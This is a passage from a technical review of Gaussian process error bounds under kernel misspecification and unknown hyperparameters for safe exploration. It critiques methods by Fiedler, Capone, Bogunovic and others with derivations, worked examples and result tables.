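| 0.01 | 100 | 6 | 4.16 | 95.84 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 12 | 4.41 | 96.67 |
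| 0.0001 | 1 | 13 | 4.64 | 97.49 |

Requiring higher confidence made the violations more common. From the first row to the last, the multiplier rose by only a fifth, while the number of allowed failures fell by a factor of 1,000.

The robust band contained every function in every repetition. However, a function of norm 2 under a kernel with unit signal variance always stays between −2 and 2. The paper uses "width" for the distance from the mean to one edge. By that definition, the band extended about 95 above and below the mean. Any band that wide would have covered all the functions, so the perfect coverage is no evidence that the margin is well chosen. Fiedler and colleagues describe the widths as showing "some conservatism", which understates how wide the band is.

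The gap between the two kernels was large. For squared exponential kernels with lengthscales 0.5 and 0.2,

$$\epsilon = \max_r \left( e^{-2r^2} - e^{-12.5r^2} \right) \approx 0.59,$$

which occurs at a distance of about 0.42. With 50 measurements, $N\epsilon$ is about 30, compared with an original $\lambda$ of 0.5. For $\delta = 0.1$ this raises the multiplier from 3.88 to about 8.6.

The paper doesn't state which $\epsilon$ the simulation used. With $\epsilon = 0.59$, the offset in the printed formula alone would typically exceed 130, so the reported widths must come from a smaller value or a somewhat different calculation.

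### Why the printed bound cannot certify anything new

A bigger problem than the large $\epsilon$ is that the offset does not vanish when the two kernels are identical, as it should. In that case $\epsilon = 0$, but $C_N(x)$ is still $(1/\lambda + \|A\|)\,\|k_N(x)\|$. This is because the proof bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their sizes, which stays large even when the matrices are equal.

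The consequences follow from the formula in three steps.

1. The posterior mean satisfies $|\mu_N(x)| \le \|k_N(x)\|\,\|A\|\,\|y_N\| \le C_N(x)\|y_N\|$. Subtracting the offset from the mean therefore never leaves anything above zero.
2. The term $\|k_N(x)\|\,C_N(x)$ in $S_N^2$ is at least as large as the reduction in variance that the measurements achieved, so $\sigma_N^2(x) + S_N^2(x) \ge k(x,x) + \epsilon$.
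3. The multiplier is at least $B$. The lower edge of the band is therefore never above $-B\sqrt{k(x,x)+\epsilon}$, and by the same argument the upper edge is never below $+B\sqrt{k(x,x)+\epsilon}$.

But the assumptions alone imply that $|f(x)| \le B\sqrt{\tilde k(x,x)} \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)+\epsilon}$. So the band excludes only values that the user could have excluded without any data, however many measurements there are and however small $\epsilon$ is. In the simulation, the range allowed by the assumptions was about ±2.5.

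A small change to the proof removes the defect. Writing $\tilde K_N$ and $\tilde k_N$ for the true kernel's values, the difference between the two GPs' weights is exactly

$$(\tilde K_N + \lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde k_N(x) - k_N(x)) - (\tilde K_N - K_N)\,w_N(x)\Big].$$

Its length is at most

$$C_N'(x) = \frac{\epsilon}{\lambda}\big(\sqrt N + N\|w_N(x)\|\big).$$

The rest of the proof uses only an upper bound on this length, so $C_N'$ can replace $C_N$ throughout. The margin then vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

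Even so, the repaired margin is only useful for very small errors in the kernel. In the simulation, noise alone makes $\|y_N\|$ about 3.5, so the offset is at least about $50\epsilon$. Keeping it below 0.5 requires $\epsilon$ below 0.01, which means knowing the lengthscale to within about 1.4%. With $\epsilon = 0.59$, the offset is still at least about 30. Both $\sqrt N$ and $\|y_N\|$ grow with the square root of the number of measurements, so the offset grows at least in proportion to $N$. Collecting more data therefore eventually makes the band wider.

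A user who can state a range of lengthscales can compute $\epsilon$ from it. For the range 0.2 to 0.5, the best working lengthscale is the geometric mean, about 0.32, which reduces $\epsilon$ from 0.59 to 0.33. The user could instead take the envelope over that range, or use lengthscale 0.2 with the larger norm bound that Bull's lemma requires. In the simulation with $\delta = 0.1$, the single band for lengthscale 0.2 would have a multiplier of about 6.5, even with the missing noise factor restored, and would extend on average only about 2 to either side of the mean. The margin uses only $\epsilon$ and ignores everything else the user knows about the shape of the true kernel.

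### Bounding the average error over a set of kernels

Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche (2018), in *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models*, keep more of that knowledge. They assume the true function is a random draw from a GP whose kernel belongs to a predefined set, with a stated range for each hyperparameter. The user fits one working GP, and the method bounds the mean square error of its predictions. The method needs no norm bound $B$ because the function is random.

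For a known true kernel $k_*$ and working weights $w$, the mean square error at $x$ is

$$k_*(x,x) - 2\,w^\top k_*(x) + w^\top (K_* + \lambda I)\,w,$$

where $\lambda$ is here the true noise variance, $K_*$ holds the true kernel's values between the measured inputs, and $k_*(x)$ holds its values between $x$ and those inputs. The user doesn't know $k_*$, so the method replaces each kernel value by the largest or smallest value in the set, whichever makes the error larger. This is easy for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, because their values rise with both the lengthscale and the signal variance. The extreme values are therefore at the ends of the stated ranges.

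In the earlier example with one measurement, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a working lengthscale of 0.5, the model's standard deviation at a distance of 0.2 is 0.40. If the true lengthscale may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, the bound on the root mean square error is 0.86. A GP with the correct lengthscale of 0.2 would have a standard deviation of 0.80, so the bound is quite tight here. It can loosen with more measurements, because it may combine the largest value for one pair of inputs with the smallest for another, a combination that no single kernel would produce.

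Beckers and colleagues simulated a system with a Matérn kernel of lengthscale 5.2 and took ten measurements. They then fitted a squared exponential kernel by maximum likelihood, which gave a lengthscale of 0.36, and the resulting model badly underestimated its error. The new bound stayed above the true error for all three hyperparameter ranges they tried, the widest of which ran up to three times the true values, but it loosened as the range widened. They chose all three ranges to contain the true values, which a user who doesn't know those values could not ensure.

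The result is weaker than a uniform error bound because it limits an average error at one input, whereas a safe set needs a band that holds at every input at once. The formula also treats the weights as fixed, although in the simulation they came from hyperparameters fitted to the same data. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) starts from the same error formula and separates the excess error caused by the wrong kernel, so it also concerns average error.

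### A function close to the assumed class

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, compare functions instead of kernels. They assume that some function $g$ with norm at most $B$ under the working kernel is within $\eta$ (their $\epsilon$) of the true function $f$ everywhere. The true function may have a much larger norm under that kernel, or lie outside the kernel's function space and have no norm.

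This assumption leads to a much smaller margin because only one kernel is involved. The measurements of $f$ differ from measurements of $g$ by at most $\eta$ each, so the GP mean shifts by at most $\sqrt N \eta\,\|w_N(x)\|$. The length of the weight vector is at most $\sigma_N(x)/\sqrt\lambda$. The ordinary band therefore still contains $g$ if the multiplier increases by $\eta\sqrt{N/\lambda}$. Safety depends on $f$, which can lie a further $\eta$ away, so the band for a safety constraint is

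$$|f(x) - \mu_N(x)| \le \left(\beta_N + \eta\sqrt{\frac N\lambda}\right)\sigma_N(x) + \eta.$$

In the single-measurement example with lengthscale 0.5 and $B = 3$, the lower edge at a distance of 0.2 was 0.64. With $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4 and the lower edge falls to 0.15. The setting still qualifies as safe, and it continues to do so for $\eta$ up to about 0.13.

The user has to know the kernel, $B$ and $\eta$ in advance, and the last two depend on each other. With a kernel that can approximate any continuous function, such as the squared exponential, each positive $\eta$ has a finite $B$ that is large enough, but a smaller $\eta$ may need a far larger $B$.

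No method can avoid the final $\eta$. Bogunovic and Krause describe a function that is zero everywhere except for a spike at a single point, which an algorithm will almost surely never sample. If the spike points downward, that point is an unsafe setting, and the data will almost surely not reveal it.

The other part of the margin can become a problem for safe exploration. At a setting that the algorithm measures repeatedly, the standard deviation falls roughly as fast as $\sqrt N$ grows, and the margin stays near $\eta$. Just beyond the border of the safe set, the standard deviation may hardly fall, but experiments at any setting increase $N$, so the margin there can grow. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the addition to the multiplier reaches 10 after 100 measurements.

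Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that does not require $\eta$ as an input. It repeatedly measures the most uncertain of the remaining actions, then uses bands that may be invalid to eliminate those that look poor. They prove that its regret, the total shortfall from always taking the best action, is of the same order as if $\eta$ were given, up to logarithmic factors. This works because a few bad choices add little to a long sum, so it doesn't help a user who must avoid even one unsafe experiment.

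### Tighter margins in 2026

For this kind of misspecification, Bogunovic and Krause's regret bound after $n$ rounds contains a term of order $\sqrt{\gamma_n}\,n\eta$, where $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements can yield. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) reduces this term to $n\eta$, up to logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ in three dimensions, this factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ is about 10 after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

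Their algorithm divides the domain into smaller regions as data accumulate and fits a separate GP in each, so the margin in a region depends on the number of measurements taken there rather than the total. The proof requires extra conditions on the kernel, which Matérn kernels satisfy. They point out that the improvement is impossible in general.

Local counting would address how the margin grows at the border of the safe set, but it isn't clear that SafeOpt could use it. SafeOpt certifies a new setting from measurements at neighbouring settings, but a GP fitted only inside a new region cannot use measurements from the adjacent region. Maran and Szepesvári prove a regret bound, not a safety guarantee, and their algorithm still requires $\eta$ and $B$.

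*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* shows how small the margin can be when the user knows the difference between the kernels. It saves computation by keeping only a finite number of the infinitely many waves that make up a kernel. The bound has two extra terms of the same form as the two in the formula above, where $\eta$ is the largest error from the omitted waves. The user can compute a limit on that error from $B$ and reduce it by keeping more waves.

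In its pendulum simulation with 400 initial measurements, the chosen accuracy adds at most 0.2 to a multiplier that already exceeds 20. But this margin covers only the omitted waves. The lengthscales came from maximising the marginal likelihood on the initial safe data, and the bound doesn't account for errors in them. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* likewise improves the band for a known kernel, so neither result tightens the margin in Theorem 5 for an unknown true kernel.

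## Deriving the bound from a probability distribution over hyperparameters

The worst-case methods described so far all need either a range of lengthscales or a limit on the difference between two kernels, which the user may not know. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, object that such methods offer no principled way to find these values. In their method, the user specifies a hyperprior, the measurements narrow it to a range of plausible lengthscales, and a worst-case calculation over that range gives the band.

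This changes the meaning of the guarantee, which now holds on average over functions drawn according to the hyperprior. The band they proved is also far too wide to use, and in their experiments they replaced its multiplier with a much smaller one.

### From a hyperprior to a box of lengthscales

Capone and colleagues assume that nature first draws the lengthscales $\ell = (\ell_1,\dots,\ell_d)$ from the hyperprior $p(\ell)$ and then draws $f$ from the GP with those lengthscales. After the measurements $y$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

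$$p(\ell \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \ell)\, p(\ell).$$

The factor $p(y\mid\ell)$ is the marginal likelihood, which most people simply maximise. With few measurements, it often falls off slowly on either side of its peak because short and long lengthscales both fit the data. The true lengthscale can then be well below the value at the peak.

The method therefore keeps a whole region. It looks for a shortest vector $\ell^L$ and a longest vector $\ell^U$ such that

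$$P\big(\ell^L \le \ell \le \ell^U \mid y\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the inequalities hold for every input. These two vectors are opposite corners of a box. In this section $\delta$ is the posterior probability outside the box, and $\rho$ is the probability that a band fails even though its lengthscales are right. Many boxes satisfy the condition, and Capone and colleagues look for the one whose corners are closest together.

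The integral over the box usually has no closed form. With one or two lengthscales, numerical integration is enough. With more, the user can run Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits lengthscales in proportion to their posterior probability, and fit the box around a share $1-\delta$ of the visited points. Laplace's method needs less computation for large data sets. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak, sets the spread from the curvature there, and uses a rectangular confidence region of that distribution as the box.

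The same construction works for the signal and noise variances if the user also gives them hyperpriors. The posterior variance increases with both, so the upper end of the range is the cautious one.

### Why the box differs from averaging over the posterior

A fully Bayesian GP also uses the posterior over lengthscales, but it averages the predictions, so an improbable lengthscale has little influence on the result. The bound accounts for every lengthscale in the box without weighting it by its probability.

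In the earlier example of a single measurement of 2 with unit signal variance and $\lambda = 0.01$, suppose the posterior gives a lengthscale of 0.5 a probability of 90% and a lengthscale of 0.2 the remaining 10%. At a distance of 0.2, the averaged prediction has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 0.49. With a multiplier of 2, its lower edge is 0.79, so the setting passes a threshold of 0. A region that holds 95% of the posterior must include both lengthscales, and the shorter one alone gives a lower edge of −0.39, so the worst-case method rejects the setting.

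Averaging is also slower at prediction time because it uses one GP for each sampled set of hyperparameters. Once the box is known, Capone and colleagues' band uses two GPs, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation.

### One band for the whole box

Their Lemma 3.3 compares the standard deviations across the box. For any lengthscales $\ell$ inside it,

$$\sigma_\ell(x) \le \gamma\,\sigma_{\ell^L}(x), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^d \frac{\ell_i^U}{\ell_i^L}}.$$

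Bull's lemma raises a norm bound by this factor, which comes from the same comparison of Fourier transforms. The short kernel multiplied by $\gamma^2$ equals the long kernel plus a third kernel. A GP with the scaled short kernel is therefore the sum of a GP with the long kernel and an independent GP. Given the same measurements, its uncertainty is at least as large as that of the GP with the long kernel alone.

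For the squared exponential kernel, Capone and colleagues found in their experiments that the inequality always held with $\gamma = 1$. They did not prove this, but a short argument does. The kernel with shorter lengthscales is the product of the kernel with longer lengthscales and a second squared exponential kernel. Let $v$ be the posterior variance at $x$ under the longer lengthscales. Subtracting $v$ from the entry for $x$ in the joint covariance matrix of $f(x)$ and the measurements leaves a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Multiplying that matrix entry by entry by the second kernel's matrix, which has ones on its diagonal, gives the joint covariance matrix under the shorter lengthscales, with $v$ still subtracted from the entry for $x$. By the Schur product theorem, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues either, so the posterior variance under the shorter lengthscales is at least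 $v$.

Theorem 3.5 then gives a single band. Let $\sqrt{\beta(\ell)}$ be a multiplier that would be valid if $\ell$ were known, let $\sigma_n$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $\ell_0$ be any working lengthscales in the box, such as those at the peak of the likelihood. If the true lengthscales are in the box, then with probability at least $1-\rho$, for all $x$,

$$|f(x)-\mu_{\ell_0}(x)| \le \gamma\left(\max_{\ell^L\le\ell\le\ell^U}\sqrt{\beta(\ell)} + \frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\right)\sigma_{\ell^L}(x).$$

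Because $f$ is a random draw, there is no norm bound $B$. The first term in the brackets is the largest value of the ordinary multiplier within the box. The second term accounts for the difference between the working mean and the mean under the true lengthscales.

The second term follows from the earlier limit on the length of a GP mean's weight vector, which here is at most $\sigma_\ell(x)/\sigma_n$. Each of the two means is therefore at most $\|y\|\sigma_\ell(x)/\sigma_n$ in absolute value, and they differ by no more than the sum of these limits. The theorem is correct, but the printed proof reaches the same constant through an invalid step, which bounds the squared norm of a difference by the sum of the two squared norms.

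The box contains the true lengthscales with probability at least $1-\delta$, and when it does, the band holds with probability at least $1-\rho$. Theorem 3.7 therefore gives a probability of at least $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$ that the band for unknown lengthscales holds. If $\delta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.05, this lower bound is about 0.90.

### The size of the proved multiplier

Suppose the user has taken ten measurements, each of size 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. There is one input, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.5, and the multiplier for a known lengthscale is 2. Then $\|y\| = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and $\gamma = \sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, so the proved multiplier is

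$$1.58 \times \left(2 + \frac{2 \times 3.16}{0.1}\right) \approx 103.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, which the squared exponential kernel allows, it is still about 65. Nearly all of it comes from the term for the difference between the means.

With such a multiplier, the band is too wide even where the standard deviation is tiny. By the inequality above, the absolute value of the working mean is at most $\gamma\|y\|\sigma_{\ell^L}(x)/\sigma_n$, and the band extends more than twice that far on either side of the mean, so it contains zero at every setting, whatever the measurements were. With a safety threshold of 0, the theorem therefore cannot certify any setting, even those the user has already measured.

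Repeating the measurement does not solve this problem. After $N$ measurements of the value 1 at a single setting, $\sigma_{\ell^L}$ has fallen roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ and $\|y\|$ has grown as $\sqrt N$, so their product stays roughly constant. With the same box, the term for the means adds about 3.2 to each side of the band however large $N$ becomes. The user could subtract a non-zero prior mean from the measurements before fitting the GP, but the band would then always contain that prior mean, so certification would be possible only where the prior mean was already above the threshold.

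Capone and colleagues knew that the term was large. They note that the user may replace it with a smaller number if the means, evaluated for different lengthscales, are close together.

### The envelope over the box

Making that suggestion rigorous leads back to the envelope, taken here over every lengthscale in the box with the ordinary multiplier $\sqrt{\beta(\ell)}$. The true lengthscales are in the box with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, and if they are, their band contains $f$ with probability at least $1-\rho$. The envelope therefore has the same guarantee of $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$ as Theorem 3.7, without $\gamma$ or the term in $\|y\|$.

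The widths differ greatly. With the single measurement of 2 and the box from 0.2 to 0.5, Theorem 3.5 gives a multiplier of about 66.

| Distance from the measurement | Envelope over the box | Band of Theorem 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | lower edge 0.79 | about 32 to either side of the mean |
| 0.2 | −0.39 to 2.82 | about 53 to either side of the mean |

With a threshold of 0, the envelope certifies the setting at a distance of 0.1.

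The envelope takes more computation than Theorem 3.5, because it needs a GP for every point on a fine grid of lengthscales, while the theorem needs only two. This is feasible for a single lengthscale, but not when each of many inputs has its own. For the squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation is largest at $\ell^L$, so only the means have to be searched.

A user can also place the hyperprior on a finite list of kernels from the start. The region then consists of the most probable kernels, added in decreasing order of posterior probability until their total reaches $1-\delta$. The envelope over them has no gaps between grid points to account for.

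### Violation rates on standard data sets

Capone and colleagues tested their method on Boston house prices, carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, wine quality scores, and Sarcos, a robot arm dataset with 21 inputs. They drew the training and test points at random, 10 times for Sarcos and 100 times for every other scenario, and measured the share of test points outside the band. They compared the method with a standard GP, whose hyperparameters maximise the likelihood, and with a fully Bayesian GP. They set $\delta = 0.05$.

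They set $\beta = 2$ for all three methods, a multiplier of $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), instead of using the proved multiplier. The new method therefore differed from the standard GP only in taking its standard deviation from the cautious corner of the box.

| Data set | Training points | Box method | Standard GP | Fully Bayesian GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Boston | 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
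| Mauna Loa | 50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mauna Loa | 300 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Wine | 200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wine | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sarcos | 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Sarcos | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | too costly |
| Sarcos | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | too costly |

The Sarcos results are the strongest evidence for the method. With 850 training points, the standard band missed almost every test point, and averaging over the hyperparameter posterior helped only a little. Using the hyperparameters at the cautious corner of the box reduced the miss rate to 8%.

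The table does not test the theorem, though, because it counts points one at a time, while a uniform error bound fails if the function leaves the band anywhere. Even with a correct model, a normal variable lies more than 1.41 standard deviations from its mean about 16% of the time. The usual argument of adding up the failure probabilities gives a multiplier of about 4.9 for a band that holds at all 10,000 pairs of drone gains with $\rho = 0.05$, even when the lengthscales are known.

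On the Boston data, the box method's violation rate rose from 19% to 35% as the training set grew from 50 to 450 points. This may be partly because the score compares noisy test outputs with a band for the noise-free function. More data narrow the band but don't reduce the noise in the test outputs. A smaller box also gives less protection if no lengthscale in it fits the function.

The two largest Sarcos runs also depart from the theory. The likelihood was so flat in places that Laplace's method could give a useless box that extended to negative lengthscales. Capone and colleagues therefore centred a normal hyperprior on the lengthscales that maximised the likelihood, and made it narrow enough for the approximation to work. Theorem 3.7 assumes that the true lengthscales were drawn from the hyperprior, which is hard to defend when the hyperprior was built from the same measurements.

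### Steering a manipulator with ten data points

The control experiment used a simulated robot arm with one link and a motor. The controller had to bring the arm to the origin, and its only model of the arm's dynamics was three GPs fitted to ten data points. Capone and colleagues do not consider ten points very few for this task, since 50 are already enough for good performance.

The band enters through the control gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. For a target tracking error $\xi$, their Theorem 4.2 sets each gain to

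$$C(x) = \frac1\xi\sqrt{\sum_{j}\bar\beta_j\,\sigma_{\ell^L_j}^2(x)},$$

where $\sqrt{\bar\beta_j}$ is the multiplier of Theorem 3.5 for the $j$-th GP. The controller reacts more strongly where the model is less certain. The theorem guarantees that the error eventually stays below $\xi$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)^m(1-\rho)^m$ for $m$ GPs. With three GPs and $\delta = 0.05$, the box alone already lowers this to 0.86.

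In 100 simulations from random starting positions, again with $\bar\beta = 2$, the new method achieved the target error of 1, while the standard and fully Bayesian GPs did not. Away from the ten data points, the cautious corner of the box gave larger standard deviations and therefore higher gains.

In this design, unlike in safe exploration, a wider band always helps, because higher gains reduce the error and the score doesn't penalize them. The hyperprior also strongly affected the result. It was uniform on lengthscales between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-2}$, which excluded longer ones before the first measurement. If the arm's states vary on a scale of about 1, as the target error suggests, a GP with such a short lengthscale learns almost nothing except very close to its ten data points.

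### What the stated probability averages over

The probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$ refers to lengthscales and functions drawn at random, given the measurements. It doesn't apply separately to each lengthscale.

In a hypothetical fleet of robots, the constraint function has a lengthscale of 0.5 for 96% of the robots and 0.2 for the other 4%. The engineer knows these shares and uses them as the hyperprior. A single measurement cannot change them, because with a fixed signal variance its likelihood is the same for every lengthscale. With $\delta = 0.05$, the region may consist of the lengthscale 0.5 alone. After a measurement of 2, with a multiplier of 2, the band at a distance of 0.2 from the measurement runs from 1.04 to 2.62. For a robot from the 4%, the true value there lies outside the band about 46% of the time and is below zero in 7% of cases. The fleet-wide guarantee still holds because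 such robots are rare. An envelope over a stated range that included 0.2 would have protected each of them.

The engineer in this example at least knew the right hyperprior. Capone and colleagues call the assumption of a hyperprior "not very restrictive" and suggest basing it on beliefs about the function, such as a limit on its slope. In their experiments they used uniform distributions with wide limits. Despite their width, such hyperpriors can be incautious when data are few, as the following calculation for one measurement shows. Each box is the central 95% of the hyperprior, and the last column gives the standard deviation at a distance of 0.2 for the shortest lengthscale in the box.

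| Uniform hyperprior | Box | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.21 to 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 to 5 | 0.32 to 4.88 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 to 50 | 1.45 to 48.8 | 0.17 |

Widening the hyperprior to include longer lengthscales can exclude short ones from the box, which makes the band narrower even though the user has claimed to know less. The printed factor $\gamma$ would partly offset this, but it is not needed for the squared exponential kernel and the experiments left it out. The hyperprior for the Boston data was uniform between 0.1 and 100, so lengthscales below 2.6 had a prior probability of only 2.5%.

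More data eventually outweigh the hyperprior, but that helps only if the function resembles a draw from one of the candidate GPs. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied fixed functions that don't. They used a close relative of the squared exponential kernel, with a lengthscale that maximises the likelihood, and considered functions whose fine detail fades at a steady polynomial rate, which makes them much rougher than draws from the squared exponential GP. For every such function, the coverage of the 95% set tends to zero as data accumulate, because the chosen lengthscale is too long. Coverage still tends to zero if the set is widened by a factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ measures the amount of data.

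A hyperprior does not remove the problem, since the sets it produces also shrink too fast to cover every function. Widening the sets by a factor of order $\log n$ restores coverage for both approaches, provided that no large share of the function's detail lies at frequencies the data cannot yet resolve. *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) also reports that sets based on a hyperprior do not cover without some restriction on the true function, and *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior* (2015) proves that they do cover under such a restriction. Hadji and Szábo measure error averaged over the inputs, in an idealised model where the user observes the whole function with noise. Their result therefore applies to a different set from the box band, but it contradicts the idea that enough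 data will make the choice of prior harmless.

### Using the band in every round of a search

Theorem 3.7 concerns one data set, but a safe search computes a new box and a new band after each experiment, and a single bad certificate can cause damage.

The difficulty is that many bands must hold at once. With $\delta = \rho = 0.05$, each band may fail with probability just under 0.10, and over 30 rounds these probabilities add up to more than 1, which gives no guarantee. The failures overlap substantially because the function and its lengthscales are the same in every round, but the theorem does not quantify the overlap. Choosing the settings adaptively does not cause this difficulty. The next setting depends only on earlier measurements, so Bayes' rule gives the same posterior as if the user had fixed the settings in advance.

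Dividing the error probability among the rounds closes this gap. To keep the boxes' total error probability at 0.05 over 30 rounds, each box must contain 99.83% of its posterior probability. The extra width then depends on how much probability the posterior places on short lengthscales, where the hyperprior matters most.

Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, show how cheap the other half of this correction is. They assume that the true prior is on a finite list $P$ and that the set of settings $\mathcal X$ is finite. One of their algorithms uses the confidence parameter

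$$\beta_t = 2\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal X|\,|P|\,\pi^2 t^2}{3\delta},$$

whose growth with the round $t$ lets a single $\delta$ cover the whole search. For 10,000 settings, five priors and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ rises only from 5.6 in the first round to 6.7 in the thirtieth.

Their results concern regret, and they also show what averaging over a hyperprior achieves. Their second algorithm draws a prior from the current posterior over the list, draws a function from that prior's GP, and tries the setting that is best for that function. If the true prior was drawn from a known hyperprior, the algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For an arbitrary prior on the list, they analyse the first algorithm instead, and one term of that bound is left unbounded. They also found errors in two earlier analyses of algorithms like the second, so proofs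 in this area deserve checking.

In *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023) applied the box method to a safe search for controller settings in a laser synchronisation system. They supplemented experiments with simulations, which required fewer resources. The unknown hyperparameters were the correlations between the simulations and the real system. They extended Theorem 3.7 to a region of correlation matrices, where the bound holds with the same probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$ for one data set, and recomputed the region by MCMC in each round.

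In Lübsen and colleagues' own tests, also simulated, each round used one evaluation of the main system and 15 of the supplementary models. The search found good settings with fewer main evaluations than two earlier safe methods. However, they dropped the term in $\|y\|$ to avoid an overly conservative band, and set $\beta = 4$. They justify this on the grounds that only the main system had to be safe, whereas the theorem covers every task. This is a reason to shrink the term but not to omit it, because the main system's predicted mean still depends on the assumed correlation.

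The hyperprior directly affects safety here too. Its shape parameter favours either strong or weak correlations, and a stronger correlation enlarges the safe set by giving the simulations more weight. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) found that such correlations are hard to learn from little data. Even small offsets between tasks can ruin the estimate if the user only standardises each task's data, and in practice the estimated correlation sometimes has the wrong sign.

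### The reasons for choosing the Bayesian setting

Capone and colleagues chose the Bayesian setting because it gives a direct way to narrow the set of candidate hyperparameters, and they saw no comparable way in the frequentist setting. A bound on the RKHS norm doesn't assign probabilities to lengthscales, so there is no posterior to use in choosing a range for each one. They call this a strong argument for the Bayesian perspective.

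This is a good argument that the method is convenient. A user with plenty of data from similar robots has a basis for choosing a hyperprior, and the method uses that knowledge, which a stated range would ignore. For a user without such data, the hyperprior is another unverified assumption, and with ten measurements it largely determines the box.

Two members of the group, Capone and Hirche, soon worked with Pleiss on *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023), which calls the 2022 method "heavily dependent on the prior" and suggests that a frequentist approach is better suited to uniform error bounds. The new method sets aside part of the data for calibration. It keeps the mean of an ordinary GP but computes the width of the band from a second set of hyperparameters, chosen to make the band as narrow as possible while covering the required share of the calibration points. The paper compares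 the two methods on intervals meant to contain all of the data.

| Data set | Width, 2022 method | Width, 2023 method | Violations, 2022 | Violations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 28.3 | 1.2 | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| Car fuel consumption | 24.1 | 1.7 | 0.65% | 0.40% |
| Wine | 24.8 | 4.7 | 0.10% | 0.07% |

The new intervals were 5 to 24 times narrower, and they had fewer violations on two of the three data sets. But their guarantee applies only to new points from the same distribution as the calibration data, with an error of at most $1/(N_{\text{cal}}+1)$ for $N_{\text{cal}}$ calibration points. During safe exploration, the calibration data can come only from settings already known to be safe, and the next experiment may lie just outside them.

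## Enlarging the model class as data arrive

A stated range and a hyperprior both require the user to make an assumption about the lengthscale before the first experiment. Some optimization algorithms avoid this by enlarging the set of functions the model allows during the search. They start with a long lengthscale and a small norm bound, then shorten the lengthscale and raise the bound. If the true function has a finite norm under some lengthscale, the growing set eventually contains it, and from then on the usual error bound holds.

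Enlarging the model class as data arrive works for finding a function's maximum, where an early mistake only reduces performance somewhat. It doesn't work for a safety limit, because the algorithm acts on early confidence bands that can be wrong.

### Regret

The theorems in this area bound regret, the shortfall from always choosing the best setting $x^*$. The regret in round $t$ is $r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and the cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum over $T$ rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret $R_T/T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows.

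Most of the algorithms below extend GP-UCB, which tries the setting where the band's upper edge is highest. If the band is valid, the upper edge at the chosen setting is at least $f(x^*)$, so the regret in that round is at most the width of the band there, $2\beta_t\sigma_t(x_t)$. If the band is too narrow, GP-UCB can settle on a local maximum because the upper edges elsewhere are too low for it to try other settings.

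### Shortening the lengthscale down to a known limit

Wang and de Freitas's 2014 algorithm re-estimates the lengthscales as it runs, keeping each between a lower and an upper limit. It reduces the upper limits when the search keeps choosing settings where the predicted variance is already low. In the version they suggest, this happens after the variance has been below the noise variance for five rounds in a row. The algorithm then halves the largest upper limits, but never takes them below the lower limit.

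On a test function with one wide and one very narrow bump, this algorithm found the narrow one, which standard methods could miss. But it can be slow. If the upper limit on the lengthscale starts at 1, the algorithm must cut it seven times to reach 0.01, the lengthscale of the narrow bump, and this takes at least 35 measurements at settings where the model was already confident.

Their regret bound depends on the lower limit on the lengthscale, so, as Ziomek and colleagues point out, it is no better than that of an algorithm that uses the shortest lengthscale throughout. Setting the limit cautiously low also loosens the bound. With the squared exponential kernel and five inputs, halving the limit multiplies the bound on the information gain by 32 and the leading term of the regret bound by about 180.

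### A-GP-UCB: a schedule with no lower limit

Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2019 algorithm, A-GP-UCB, removes the lower limit. The user supplies an initial lengthscale $\ell_0$ ($\theta_0$ in the paper), an initial norm bound $B_0$, and two increasing functions $g(t)$ and $b(t)$ that start at 1. With $d$ inputs, each round runs as follows.

1. Set the lengthscale to $\ell_0/g(t)$.
2. Set the norm bound to $B_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d B_0$.
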